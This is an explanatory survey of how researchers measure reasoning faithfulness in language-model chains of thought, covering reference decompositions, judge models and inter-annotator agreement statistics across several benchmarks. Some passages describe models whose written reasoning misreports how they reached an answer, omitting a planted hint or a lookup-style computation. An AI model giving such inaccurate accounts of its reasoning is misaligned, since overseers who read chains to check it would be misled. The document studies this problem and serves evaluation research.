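# Measuring Reasoning Faithfulness When the Correct Intermediate Steps Are Contested

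## Reasoning steps, reference decompositions and the meanings of faithfulness

A chain of thought (or chain) is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Some models write one because the prompt tells them to think step by step, and others do so because their training rewarded it or included worked examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, say this improves performance in mathematics and commonsense reasoning because a model can split a problem into smaller ones and combine the results. People can also read and check the chain.

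Suppose a shop sells pens at 3 pounds each with 25% off, and a customer buys 12. The total is 27 pounds, which can be worked out in at least three ways. Route A multiplies first to get 36 pounds, then reduces that by a quarter to get 27. Route B discounts each pen to 2.25 pounds, then multiplies by 12 to get 27. Route C also starts with 36, but calculates the discount of 9 as a separate step before subtracting it to get 27. All three are correct, but A and B share no intermediate result, and C is more fine-grained than A because it splits A's second step in two.

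Each route is a decomposition, a division of the problem into intermediate steps that lead to the answer. A step is one unit of a chain as marked off by the evaluator, such as a sentence or a line of calculation. A reference is a decomposition that people write or approve in order to score chains against it. Even in the pen example, someone has to decide whether a model that took Route B did anything wrong when the reference is Route A.

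### Why evaluators look past the answer

Grading only the answer would avoid that difficulty but miss flawed reasoning, since models fairly often reach correct answers through flawed chains. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions and labelled whether each answer was correct and, separately, where the first false step occurred. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step. Lee and Hockenmaier's (2025) survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cites a much higher figure for olympiad-level mathematics, where invalid chains with correct answers reach 51.8%. The rate evidently depends a good deal on the problems and the models.

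Part of the explanation is that long chains contain abandoned attempts. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which earlier steps each step relied on and found that 79.6% of errors had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Counting errors can therefore make a chain look worse than the argument it ends up with, and judging the chain by a correct answer can make it look better.

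Flawed reasoning steps matter to developers because they train models on reasoning chains. *PRO-Step* (2026) compared two ways of choosing preferred examples to train a model that answers questions from retrieved documents. Selecting by outcome alone let in 19.8% of chains with a flawed step and a successful ending, and selecting with step-level scores reduced this to 10.7%.

Other researchers read chains of thought to find out what a model is doing. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and 217 of them based a main method or a safety claim on treating the chain as an account of the model's internal computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so. Researchers who use chains this way need the steps to be the ones the model relied on, which is a different property from correctness and much harder to check.

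### Four properties of a step

Discussions of "faithful reasoning" conflate at least four properties. A step can have any one of them and lack another, as the example of the pens shows.

| Property | What the evaluator compares the step with | A step that has it and lacks another |
|---|---|---|
| Process faithfulness | The computation that actually produced the answer | The model miscalculates 12 × 3 as 38, writes "38" and works on from there: process-faithful, not valid |
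| Context faithfulness | The documents or premises supplied to the model | "Each pen costs 3 pounds", copied correctly from an out-of-date price list: context-faithful, but false and so not valid |
| Step validity | The facts, and the steps that came before | "36 less a quarter is 27", from a model that really took 27 from a hint in the prompt: valid, not process-faithful |
| Plausibility | A human reader's sense of what is convincing | "25% off means dividing by 1.25, so 28.80": plausible to a hurried reader, not valid |

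The literature does not use "faithfulness" consistently. Lee and Hockenmaier report that it most commonly means logical consistency with the question and the previous steps, which covers context faithfulness and part of step validity, while other researchers use it to mean an accurate report of the model's internal reasoning. The explicit contrast between process and context faithfulness comes from *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied documents.

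Step validity has two parts, logic and factual support, and a step can have one without the other. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chain that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and infers that Texas has more people. The inference is correct, but the figure for Texas is wrong. The annotators therefore labelled logic and factual support in separate tasks, and in the logic task they assumed that every outside fact was true.

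Barez and colleagues set four conditions for process faithfulness. The steps must matter to the answer, so that replacing a step with its negation would change the result. The answer must depend on those steps and not on some unmentioned factor. The chain must disclose all the critical causes, although it need not list every internal operation. And the reasoning must be sound. This last condition fits poorly with the others, because Barez and colleagues grant that a chain can accurately report a model's bad reasoning, yet they count soundness among conditions they call jointly necessary. It is cleaner to assess soundness under step validity, so that the model which wrote "38" and used 38 counts as faithful but is marked down for its arithmetic.

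An explanation can also match the reference decomposition without being faithful. Barez and colleagues cite an example from interpretability research, in which researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found a mixture of calculation and something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits in columns. Every step of that description is valid, and a human reference for addition would very probably contain the same steps. The description would then get full marks when compared with the reference, even though it omits the lookup part of the process.

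Researchers don't observe the process directly, so they measure it through proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The choice of proxy can matter a lot. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to 10,276 chains from cases where a planted hint had changed the model's answer, to decide whether each chain acknowledged the hint. A search for telltale phrases counted 74.4% of the chains as faithful. The same search backed by a panel of language models gave 82.6%, and a single stricter model gave 69.7%. Among the models tested, Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the search with the panel and seventh under the single stricter model.

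### Jacovi and Goldberg's argument

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that asking people cannot settle such disputes when they concern process faithfulness. To judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, a person would have to know that reasoning, and people want explanations because they don't know it. They can judge only whether the explanation convinces them, which is a measure of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg were writing about explanations of language-processing models in general, but the argument applies to chains with little change.

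They also argued that an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and that gold labels, the answers or explanations that people mark as right, bring in human expectations of what the model ought to do. In the pens problem, a Route A reference records how some person would price pens. If a model calculates by Route B, scoring against that reference gives it a lower mark for writing Route B than for writing Route A.

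Human evaluation also can't establish faithfulness by showing that explanations are useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions without learning anything about how the model reached its output.

The argument does not hold in every case, because a reader can sometimes catch an unfaithful chain from the text alone. Barez and colleagues describe a chain that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, uses the correct value, 13, to add up the perimeter. The written calculation did not supply the number the model used. But a chain with no visible inconsistency may still misreport how the model reached its answer.

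Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, built a dataset on such visible signs. They concede that the model's internal path is unobservable, and had two experts label over 1,000 chains as faithful or unfaithful from the text. The experts labelled 189 chains with wrong answers faithful and 185 with correct answers unfaithful, so they were not simply grading answers, but they may not have been detecting the model's process either. In one published example, the model is asked what "coma" originally stood for, traces the word to Greek, and correctly concludes that it did not stand for anything. The experts labelled this chain unfaithful. Their stated reason is that it overturns its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the reversal is hard to find in the steps, and the label gives no evidence of what the model computed.

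Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, later tested directly whether readers can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning affect later ones. They deleted single sentences from chains on simple arithmetic problems and recorded whether the model then wrote a different later sentence. They showed 80 readers the chains and asked which of four earlier sentences had changed a later one when deleted. The readers were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When at least half of them chose the same option, that option was right only about 40% of the time, so agreement among readers was poor evidence that they were right.

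In one of the questions, removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters", but removing the sentence that gave the details of the sprints did not. Deletion of this kind detects whatever prompts the next wording, which is not quite what people mean when they say that one step depends on another. Still, the instructions told the readers exactly what the test was, and they could see the sentence that the model wrote instead. The result supports the 2020 argument, at least for short arithmetic and the two models tested. It also helps explain why some researchers prefer experiments on the model itself, such as step ablation, in which they remove or corrupt a step to see whether the answer changes.

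Human annotators can still judge the other properties. They can check whether 36 less a quarter is 27, or whether the price list gives 3 pounds, without knowing anything about the model's internals.

### Where a reference enters

The most visible use of a reference is as a chain for other chains to match. *MME-CoT* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning about images, calculates recall, the share of human-annotated key steps that a judge model (a language model that scores another model's chain) finds in the chain under test. Suppose the reference is Route A and the key steps are its two results, 36 and 27. A chain that follows Route C contains both and scores 2 out of 2, while a chain that follows Route B contains only the 27 and scores 1 out of 2. If the reference is Route C instead, a chain that follows Route A scores 2 out of 3 because it lacks the 9. None of these chains contains a mistake,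 yet their scores range from a half to one.

Benchmark designers know about this and match steps less strictly. When a question has several methods, *MME-CoT* scores against the closest one. The grading prompt in *DRT* (2026) counts a reference step as matched even if the model has merged it with another or split it up. This handles the difference between Routes A and C but helps less with Route B, which never reaches 36 in any form.

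A judge can also use a reference as an aid when deciding whether each step of the chain is right. *VCR-Bench* (2025), which covers reasoning about video, uses its reference steps in both ways. It matches the model's steps against them to calculate recall, and it gives them to the judge as guidance to calculate precision, the share of the model's own steps that are accurate.

Guidance of this sort can fail in ways that the overall score hides. Yeadon and colleagues gave judge models only the last line of a reference, the correct answer, and told them that it was certain. Average accuracy, with sound and flawed chains weighted equally, rose from 0.637 to 0.796. Among flawed chains with a wrong answer, the share that the judges caught rose by 0.299. The judges showed no evidence of improvement on chains with a correct answer and a false step (the estimated change was −0.083, with an interval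 that included zero). The researchers then told judges reading error-free chains that a false answer was certainly correct. The share of these chains that the judges flagged as faulty rose by 0.580, and in 82.9% of the newly flagged cases they placed the supposed error at an interior step.

The third way a reference can enter is the hardest to notice, because nobody writes it down. An annotator or judge model may rely on an unstated idea of which steps should be there. The most common fault in the data of Shen and colleagues is "step skipping", at 24.36%, which they define as bypassing "essential intermediate reasoning steps". Which steps count as essential may depend on the annotator. One who calculates discounts as in Route C might feel that Route A jumps from 36 to 27. By contrast, when Yeadon and colleagues label false steps, they do not count a gap in the justification as an error by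 itself. Lee and Hockenmaier mention that the sentence "A part of something is present in that something" is marked as a necessary step in one dataset but not in another.

A judge model that is given no reference may use its own solution as one. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models such a judge as first solving the problem and then comparing the response with its own solution. The paper limits this assumption to tasks with a single answer and no rubric, and acknowledges that a quick local check, such as checking units or one step in a proof, can be done without solving the problem first.

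### Agreement beyond chance

If a reference or a label depends on someone's judgement, it matters whether another person would have judged the same way. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often independent annotators give the same label, and the usual statistics correct for agreement that would occur by chance.

Suppose two annotators each label 100 steps as faithful or unfaithful. Both say faithful on 80 and both say unfaithful on 5. On 7 steps only the first says faithful, and on 8 only the second does. Their raw agreement is 85 out of 100, or 0.85. But the first annotator says faithful 87% of the time and the second 88%, so they would often coincide even if neither looked at the steps. By chance they would both say faithful on 0.87 × 0.88 = 0.766 of the steps and both say unfaithful on 0.13 × 0.12 = 0.016, which makes about 0.78 altogether. Cohen's kappa is the part of the possible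 agreement above chance that they actually achieved:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.850 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Kappa is only 0.31 here, despite raw agreement of 0.85, because the unfaithful label is rare. Of the 20 steps that at least one annotator called unfaithful, both called only 5 unfaithful. If the labels had been balanced, with both annotators calling 43 steps faithful and 42 unfaithful and disagreeing on the other 15, raw agreement would still be 0.85 but kappa would be 0.70.

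In a more extreme case from Young's data, where the hint was an appeal to someone's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed on 56.5% of chains, and kappa was 0.06. One classifier labeled 97.3% of the chains faithful and the other 53.9%, so they would agree on about 54% by chance. On the conventional scale that Young uses, a kappa up to 0.20 is slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair and 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate.

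Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators, even when some labels are missing. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. A single alpha doesn't show where annotators disagree. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared pairs of answers and reached an alpha of 0.47, but most of their disagreements were over whether to call a tie. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.59 to 0.83 on the comparisons where both picked a winner.

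## How far annotators agree about reasoning steps

Annotators who read the same chain usually agree about whether its answer is right. They agree less about whether the reasoning contains a mistake, and much less about which step the mistake is in. A handful of studies measured this agreement while annotators were working separately, before adjudication (settling on one label through discussion or a further judge). The figures for *GRACE* and *FaithCoT-Bench* were measured after the annotators had talked, so they are not directly comparable.

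### First errors in physics solutions

The fullest account comes from Yeadon and colleagues, whose 237 physics solutions supplied the earlier examples of correct answers with false steps. They took their questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, and kept the 99 physics questions that had no images, had an exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question in numbered steps, with instructions to put one logical operation in each. The numbering gave all annotators the same step boundaries, though they could still disagree about which step was wrong.

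A pilot study of agreement used nine of the questions. The lead author labelled the solutions to three of them to serve as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently labelled the 18 solutions to the other six questions. Pairs of annotators agreed at a rate of 0.930 on whether the final answer was correct, and all six agreed on this for 15 of the 18 solutions. Pairwise agreement was 0.859 on whether a solution contained any error, but only 0.434 on the exact step of the first error. Counting neighbouring steps as a match raised that last figure to 0.643.

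None of these figures corrects for chance agreement, which can be high when annotators give most solutions the same rating. In the pilot, annotators also rated each solution's coherence, and 92.2% of their 103 ratings were the same value. Two people who each gave that rating 92.2% of the time at random, without reading the solutions, would agree on at least 85% of them. The researchers dropped the coherence rating and a label for the type of error because almost everyone used the same one or two options.

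Some of the rise from 0.434 to 0.643 also comes from chance. In a ten-step solution, two people who pick steps at random choose the same step 10% of the time and steps at most one apart 28% of the time. As a rough check, suppose that 37% of pairs identify the same step and the rest pick at random. Exact agreement would then be about 0.43, and agreement within one step about 0.55. The observed 0.643 is higher, so near misses are more common than chance would produce, but the excess accounts for a little under half of the rise.

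Near misses happen for a good reason. Yeadon and colleagues remark that two adjacent steps were often both defensible as the first error, and they were uncertain where an error first becomes explicit. In the pens problem, a chain might write "Now take off the 25% by division" in step 2 and "36 / 1.25 = 28.80" in step 3. One annotator might mark step 2 because it introduces the wrong method, while another marks step 3 because the wrong number appears there.

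Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions in the main study. Counting solutions to questions that the researchers later excluded, they returned 204 sets of labels for 198 different solutions, so hardly any solution had labels from more than one physicist. The main study therefore provides almost no evidence about agreement between people. It compares the physicists with a separate AI arm, in which Claude Opus 4.8 labelled every solution, GPT-5.5 argued against the labels and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled the solutions independently, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing those labels too.

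The physicists and the AI arm gave the same verdict on the final answer in 95.6% of the solutions that both covered. They agreed on whether the reasoning contained an error in 79.3%. When both identified a faulty step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time. Picking steps uniformly at random would have produced 15.1% agreement, so the chance-corrected figure is (0.514 − 0.151) / (1 − 0.151), or about 0.43. If each arm found wrong answers and reasoning errors about as often as the final labels do (83 and 107 of the 237 solutions), the corrected figures for the other two judgements are roughly 0.90 for the answer and 0.58 for the presence of an error. Even after correcting for chance, agreement is highest on the final answer and lowest on which step is faulty. The step figure also excludes solutions in which only one arm found an error, so the two arms disagreed about where the reasoning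 failed more often than 51.4% suggests.

Disputes were most common over solutions that reached the correct answer but contained a false step. The lead author had to set the label himself for 16 of these 24 solutions, compared with 26 of the other 213. He could not see which arm had proposed which label.

### Why exploration divides annotators

When the pilot annotators compared notes, they found that they disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, in which a model proposes an approach, finds that it does not work and moves on. Some readers will treat a chain as a record of everything the model asserted and mark a mistake in an abandoned attempt. Others will treat it as an argument for the final answer and ignore anything the argument doesn't use. An instruction to find the first error leaves both readings open.

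The choice can also move the label by several steps. If an abandoned attempt contains a false claim in step 3 and the surviving argument goes wrong in step 9, one annotator marks step 3 and the other marks step 9. Both agree that the solution contains an error, which helps explain how agreement can be high on whether an error exists but poor on the exact step.

Yeadon and colleagues set a rule that trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is. A model can apply conservation of energy correctly and then abandon the idea without error, but applying it incorrectly counts as an error at that step. Mistakes count even if the model later corrects them. In one solution to a problem about quantum channels, the model claimed that a quantity called the Choi rank was one, calculated several steps later that it was *d*, and returned to a correct bound.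 The early claim counts as the first error even though the final derivation does not use it.

The dataset would have been considerably different if the researchers had counted only errors in the argument for the answer. Of the 24 correct answers with a false step, 15 would then have had no error, because eight had an error that the model repaired or made while exploring, and seven had a false side remark that the answer did not need. Another seven had a numerical or algebraic error that happened not to affect the result. Only two had an argument that failed in substance.

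### Two defensible values in one question

Annotators disagree about how to read a chain when it contains exploration, but sometimes they disagree about the problem itself. Yeadon and colleagues dropped 11 more questions during labelling, some because they were badly posed and others because more than one answer was defensible. One of the dropped questions uses Basquin's law, a power law that relates the size of a repeated load to the number of cycles a metal part survives. Solving it requires a value for the maximum number of cycles. The reference answer uses 10⁷, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice and gives a different answer. With an exponent of −0.1, a plausible value for a metal, the choice changes the calculated stress by about 26%.

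An annotator who assumes 10⁷ could mark the step that assumes 10⁶ as the first false step, since the guidelines count an incorrect assumption about the problem as an error. A colleague who also assumes 10⁶ would find nothing wrong. Because their disagreement comes from their assumptions, reading the chain more carefully would not resolve it. This case is harder than the pens problem, where all three routes arrive at 27. The researchers removed such questions, so the agreement figures from the main study cover only problems they believed had a single answer.

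### Factual questions and routine puzzles

Two older studies, both of models now long out of date, show how much agreement depends on the material. In 2024 Jacovi and colleagues published REVEAL, a dataset of reasoning chains that answer questions about general knowledge and sport or estimate quantities. They selected and trained 13 annotators over three pilot rounds and collected five labels for most items. The annotators compared each factual step with passages from Wikipedia and labelled it fully supported, partially supported, contradicted or unsupported. They also judged whether each logical step followed from the question and the earlier steps. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the factual steps and 0.46 for the logical ones, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

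Jacovi and colleagues treated a step as undecided if fewer than three of the five annotators chose the same label for it, and moved the whole answer to a separate set called REVEAL-Open. In their example, two annotators called a factual step partially supported, two called it contradicted and one called it fully supported. They moved 18% of the answers under this rule. The rule is lenient, since a step with a three-to-two split stays in the main set with the majority's label.

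By contrast, annotators agreed almost completely on BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of chains written by Google's PaLM 2 model. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) labels these chains with the location of the first mistake. At least three non-expert annotators read each chain, judged each step right or wrong, and stopped at the first wrong one. Alpha was 0.979 for sorting words alphabetically, 0.998 for tracking shuffled objects, 0.996 for logical deduction and 0.984 for arithmetic.

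Agreement was unusually high, largely because Tyen and colleagues picked tasks in which mistakes were likely to be unambiguous. In their published example, a model sorting four words leaves one out in its fourth step. For a fifth task, matching brackets, they mostly did without annotators. The chains varied so little in wording and method that a program could generate the expected steps and compare them with the model's.

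The dataset also helps rule out two explanations for the physicists' trouble. The word-sorting chains average 11.7 steps, about as many as the flawed physics solutions, so length alone does not make a first error hard to agree on. A correct final answer does not make the error hard to agree on either. In the logical deduction task, 45 of the 300 chains had correct answers and the annotators marked a mistake in 294, so at least 39 had both. The annotators still agreed almost perfectly on this task.

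High agreement, such as the alpha of 0.984 in the arithmetic task, does not guarantee that the labels are right. In that task, 255 chains had wrong answers but only 238 were labeled as containing a mistake, so at least 17 chains with wrong answers had no step labeled as faulty. Most of the annotators may have missed the same mistakes, or the automatic check may have rejected some answers because of their format.

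### Labels for roles, links and styles

Annotators can also agree well on long, untidy chains if they do not have to say which steps are wrong. For *ReasoningFlow*, four of the researchers annotated 31 chains about mathematics, physics and chemistry, with two working on each chain. They labelled each step with one of eight roles, such as planning, reasoning or reflection, and recorded whether and how each step led to each later one. Before the two annotators discussed their differences, alpha was 0.885 for the roles and 0.919 for the links.

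One of the researchers had already divided the chains into steps, so these figures, too, assume that everyone accepts the same steps. Within that limit they are impressive, and they contrast with those from the physics pilot. The scheme has labels for checking an earlier result, for backtracking and for contradicting an earlier step, so an annotator can record an abandoned attempt without deciding whether it counts as an error. Most disagreements were about whether to label a step as reasoning or as something else. In the published example, the step is that since Z is a midpoint, the midpoint formula will give the coordinates of X. One annotator labelled it reasoning and the other planning. Disagreements about links often followed from this, because a link's label depends on the role of the step it starts from.

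Agreement was much lower in an October 2026 study of reasoning styles, *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026), which examined inferences on which formal logic and ordinary usage differ. For instance, the standard logic of obligation allows one to conclude from "you ought to recycle the bottle" that you ought to recycle it or burn it at home, which most people would reject. Two annotators labelled the style of 34 whole chains from each of two related models as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. Cohen's kappa was 0.29 for the model specially trained in reasoning and 0.15 for the other.

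The annotators had also noted whether each chain explicitly used logical expressions, appealed to everyday interpretation, or expressed uncertainty. Ozeki and colleagues used a fixed rule to rebuild the style labels from these notes, without any new annotation. For example, a chain with only logical expressions was labelled formal, and one with both logical and everyday signs was labelled a conflict. Kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only from 0.15 to 0.19 for the other model.

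They interpret this to mean that the two annotators noticed much the same things in the reasoning model's chains but disagreed about how to sum them up in one label, whereas in the other model's chains they had often noticed different things. This is plausible, but 34 chains is a small sample. If chance agreement is around 0.4, a rise from 0.29 to 0.48 means the annotators agreed on about four more chains.

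### Why the figures do not form a ranking

The table shows why it would be a mistake to rank these results and conclude that people agree about links between steps, partly agree about facts and logic, and disagree about physics.

| Study | What the annotators labelled | Annotators | Agreement before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues, pilot | First false step in each of 18 physics solutions | Six, after training | 0.434 exact, not corrected for chance |
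| Jacovi and colleagues | Support for each factual step (four labels); correctness of each logical step (two labels) | Usually five per item, from a trained pool of 13 | Alpha 0.49 and 0.46 |
| Tyen and colleagues | First wrong step in 300 chains for each of four tasks | At least three non-experts per chain | Alpha 0.979 to 0.998 |
| *ReasoningFlow* | Role of each step (eight labels); link between each pair of steps (15 labels, including "no link") | Two researchers per chain | Alpha 0.885 and 0.919 |
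| Ozeki and colleagues | Style of each whole chain (four labels) | Two | Kappa 0.29 and 0.15 |

Annotators have more to disagree about when there are more labels to choose from. If Jacovi and colleagues had merged "partially supported" with "unsupported", every dispute over which of the two applied would have disappeared without any annotator changing their mind. A first-error label has one possible value for each step in the chain, plus one for "no error".

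Chance agreement differs even more. In REVEAL's main set, 87.5% of the logical steps are correct, so two annotators who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree about 78% of the time. An alpha of 0.46 then corresponds to raw agreement of about 88%. That is slightly above the pilot's raw agreement of 85.9% on whether a physics solution contains an error, although 0.46 looks far worse. In *ReasoningFlow*, almost every pair of steps is unconnected. If about 2% of pairs have a link, random labelling would produce agreement of around 96%, which is why the researchers' use of alpha matters so much there. Correcting for chance makes these figures more comparable, but judging links is still a different task from judging errors.

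The annotators also had very different preparation. Those who labelled *ReasoningFlow* belonged to the team that devised the labels, and probably agreed more than strangers would after reading the same instructions. The annotators of BIG-Bench Mistake needed no expertise because anyone can check the order of a list. On physics problems, low agreement may mean that the problem allows two views or that one annotator did not follow the argument.

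Researchers can also raise agreement by choosing which chains to measure it on. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had two AI models label each step in chains about audio recordings. Two people then independently reviewed 200 chains and agreed on more than 95% of error positions and more than 85% of error types. The 200 came only from chains on which the two models had already agreed completely, so the figures leave out the chains most likely to cause disagreement.

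The physics data show the same effect. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the AI arm and the final label all picked the same step, AI monitors working without the reference answer found that step 38.2% of the time, compared with 26.1% across all 107 flawed solutions. Yeadon and colleagues point out that choosing solutions for agreement also selects those with clearer errors.

Comparisons within a study are safer. The six pilot annotators all read the same 18 solutions, and their agreement was 0.930 on the answer and 0.434 on the step. Differences in expertise or choice of problems cannot account for that gap.

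### Four causes of disagreement

Even a fair comparison would not show why people disagree, and an evaluator needs to know because different causes have different remedies. Disagreement has at least four causes.

The simplest cause of disagreement is a slip, where an annotator misreads a line or gets a sum wrong and would correct the label if someone pointed this out. Of the 52 logical steps in REVEAL-Open with low agreement, 42.31% involved a calculation or unit conversion that was difficult to verify. Slips probably explain some of those disputes, although the category only means that the step was hard to check. Using more annotators or giving them a calculator would help correct slips.

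Unclear guidelines make even careful annotators disagree. Examples include the treatment of exploration in the physics pilot and the choice between "formal" and "mixed" for a chain that is only partly formal. In REVEAL, 23.62% of the 199 factual steps with low agreement involved the definitions of the labels, especially the line between partial support and no support. Even "follows from the earlier steps" can be unclear. Someone trained in logic may accept the inference about recycling or burning the bottle while someone else rejects it, and both may be applying the instruction as they understand it. Researchers can settle such cases by rewriting the guidelines, but they have to decide which reading they want.

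Annotators may also disagree about how much a step can leave unsaid, even when they agree about what the chain says and what the instruction means. This was the most common complication among the factual steps in REVEAL-Open, at 25.63%. For example, some annotators would not call an animal a predator when the passage said only that it had prey, while others took the inference for granted. For 13.07% of the steps, the missing knowledge was more specialised, such as the rules of a sport.

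Yeadon and colleagues don't count a missing justification as an error by itself. This changes the threshold for an error, but annotators still have to decide whether the unsupported claim is plausible. An expert might accept a one-line step that a newcomer would need five lines to believe.

Finally, people may have different valid routes in mind. The Basquin question is the clearest example in these studies. Better instructions could require everyone to use 10⁷, but that would be a convention, and a solution with 10⁶ would be just as sound.

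### What each study can tell apart

REVEAL separates these causes better than the other studies because its annotators wrote a justification for every label. The justifications can also show that people chose the same label for different reasons. Jacovi and colleagues read the justifications for the disputed steps and sorted the disputes into 13 categories, which makes it possible to tell unclear labels from different thresholds. However, one step can belong to several categories, and the researchers did the sorting after the fact, from what the annotators had chosen to write.

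None of the 13 categories covers different valid routes. The annotators judged the steps they were shown, so an unusual route would cause a dispute only if someone thought one of its steps was false, unsupported or irrelevant. Disputes about relevance complicated 23.08% of the low-agreement logical steps, but Jacovi and colleagues attribute these disputes to steps that were borderline or hard to follow.

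In the physics pilot, discussion among the annotators revealed one problem with the guidelines, which the researchers fixed before the main study. The remaining disagreement is harder to diagnose because the physicists added notes to their labels only where they felt one was needed. When a physicist marks step 4 and the AI arm marks step 6, either may have made a mistake, or they may have different thresholds for marking a step. Nor can we tell how much the fix helped by comparing the pilot's 0.434 with the main study's 51.4%, because the first figure compares people with one another and the second compares people with AI models.

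BIG-Bench Mistake nearly isolates slips, because its tasks leave little room for the other causes of disagreement. Slips barely lower agreement on easy material. They are presumably more frequent in graduate-level physics, but how much more can't be estimated from this dataset.

*ReasoningFlow* shows where the boundaries between labels are unclear, and the researchers used the disagreements to improve their definitions. Ozeki and colleagues can distinguish a poor rule for combining observations from a chain that is hard to interpret. Neither study measured agreement on whether the steps were right, so their figures don't show whether annotators agree on how large a gap is acceptable or on which alternative routes are valid. None of these designs has the same annotator label the same chain twice, some weeks apart, which would test directly for slips.

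Low agreement on labels therefore does not show that a problem has several valid decompositions. Suppose a chain for the pens problem says that 12 × 3 is 36, that a quarter of 36 is 8, and that 36 − 8 is 28. One annotator marks the second step as the first error. Another skims the division, notices that 28 is the wrong total, and marks the third. They disagree even though both have Route C in mind.

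Conversely, the same two people may both mark a correct chain that follows Route B as free of errors. They then agree perfectly, even though Route B shares no intermediate results with the method they would have used.

To establish that there are several valid decompositions, someone has to produce them and check each one. Yeadon and colleagues did this for the Basquin question, citing one engineering paper for 10⁷ cycles and another for 10⁶ to support their claim that both values are standard. Their case would hold even if all their annotators had preferred the same value.

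## The case for one reference settled by adjudication

Researchers who want one settled reference can accept that several routes lead to 27 pounds. They claim that once a model has written a particular chain, each step either passes or fails under a stated rule, and that a good rule will pass both Route A and Route B. On this view, annotators disagree mainly because the rule is vague or because someone made a mistake. Both problems can be fixed by defining the terms, training the annotators, having two people label every chain, and bringing in a third where they differ, which produces one usable label per step.

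The agreement figures support this view. Annotators agreed almost perfectly on BIG-Bench Mistake, where the tasks left little to interpret. The physicists disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, which a written rule could at least address. Building a whole dataset this way is a harder test of the view.

### A rule that admits other routes

In an early example, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared rewarding a model for right answers with rewarding it for right steps on grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a "major mistake". A step contained a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution.

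The rule works well on the pens problem. Even with Route A as the reference, an annotator has no grounds to fault a chain that follows Route B, because 2.25 is the right discounted price and the chain can still reach 27. The rule also settles the case where one annotator marks "Now take off the 25% by division" and another marks the wrong number on the next line. The plan to divide is the first major mistake, because the model would have to undo it to reach the correct answer.

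These solutions were short, with about six steps each in the training data. The rule is harder to apply to long exploratory chains, because a model that tries a harmless approach and then drops it has undone something. Read literally, the rule counts the attempt as a mistake, but the physics guidelines do not. Someone would have to amend the rule, and defenders of a single adjudicated reference would say that the method is supposed to work this way.

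Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate annotators on solutions where three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake, and admitted the 21 who got at least three out of four right. They assigned a fifth of the training problems to two annotators each, and dropped anyone who agreed with the other annotator less than 75% of the time. Dropping these four annotators and removing ambiguous problems eliminated about 20% of the data. On inspection, the dropped annotators had typically made errors where they disagreed, which is good direct evidence that slips cause disagreement. Kappa for the first wrong step was then 0.915, but this is biased slightly upwards because the researchers measured agreement on the same problems they had used to filter the annotators.

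The same method did much worse on solutions with correct answers. Here two qualified annotators judged whether the whole solution was sound, and kappa was only 0.34, with raw agreement of 87%. Kappa was lower partly because flawed solutions were rare, but the annotators also seldom faulted the same ones. On average across the ten models tested, 2.4% of solutions were faulted by both annotators and 13.6% by at least one. For the model with the lowest error rate, the annotators never faulted the same solution. Grading the final answer cannot catch flaws in solutions with correct answers, and Uesato and colleagues suggest that these flaws are subtler than the clear-cut mistakes that usually come with wrong answers.

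The two annotators' verdicts were averaged and reported with their range, and their disputes were not adjudicated. One model's error rate is 19.8% on average, 7.9% if both annotators must object, and 31.7% if one objection is enough. The rule for combining labels can therefore change the result by a factor of four.

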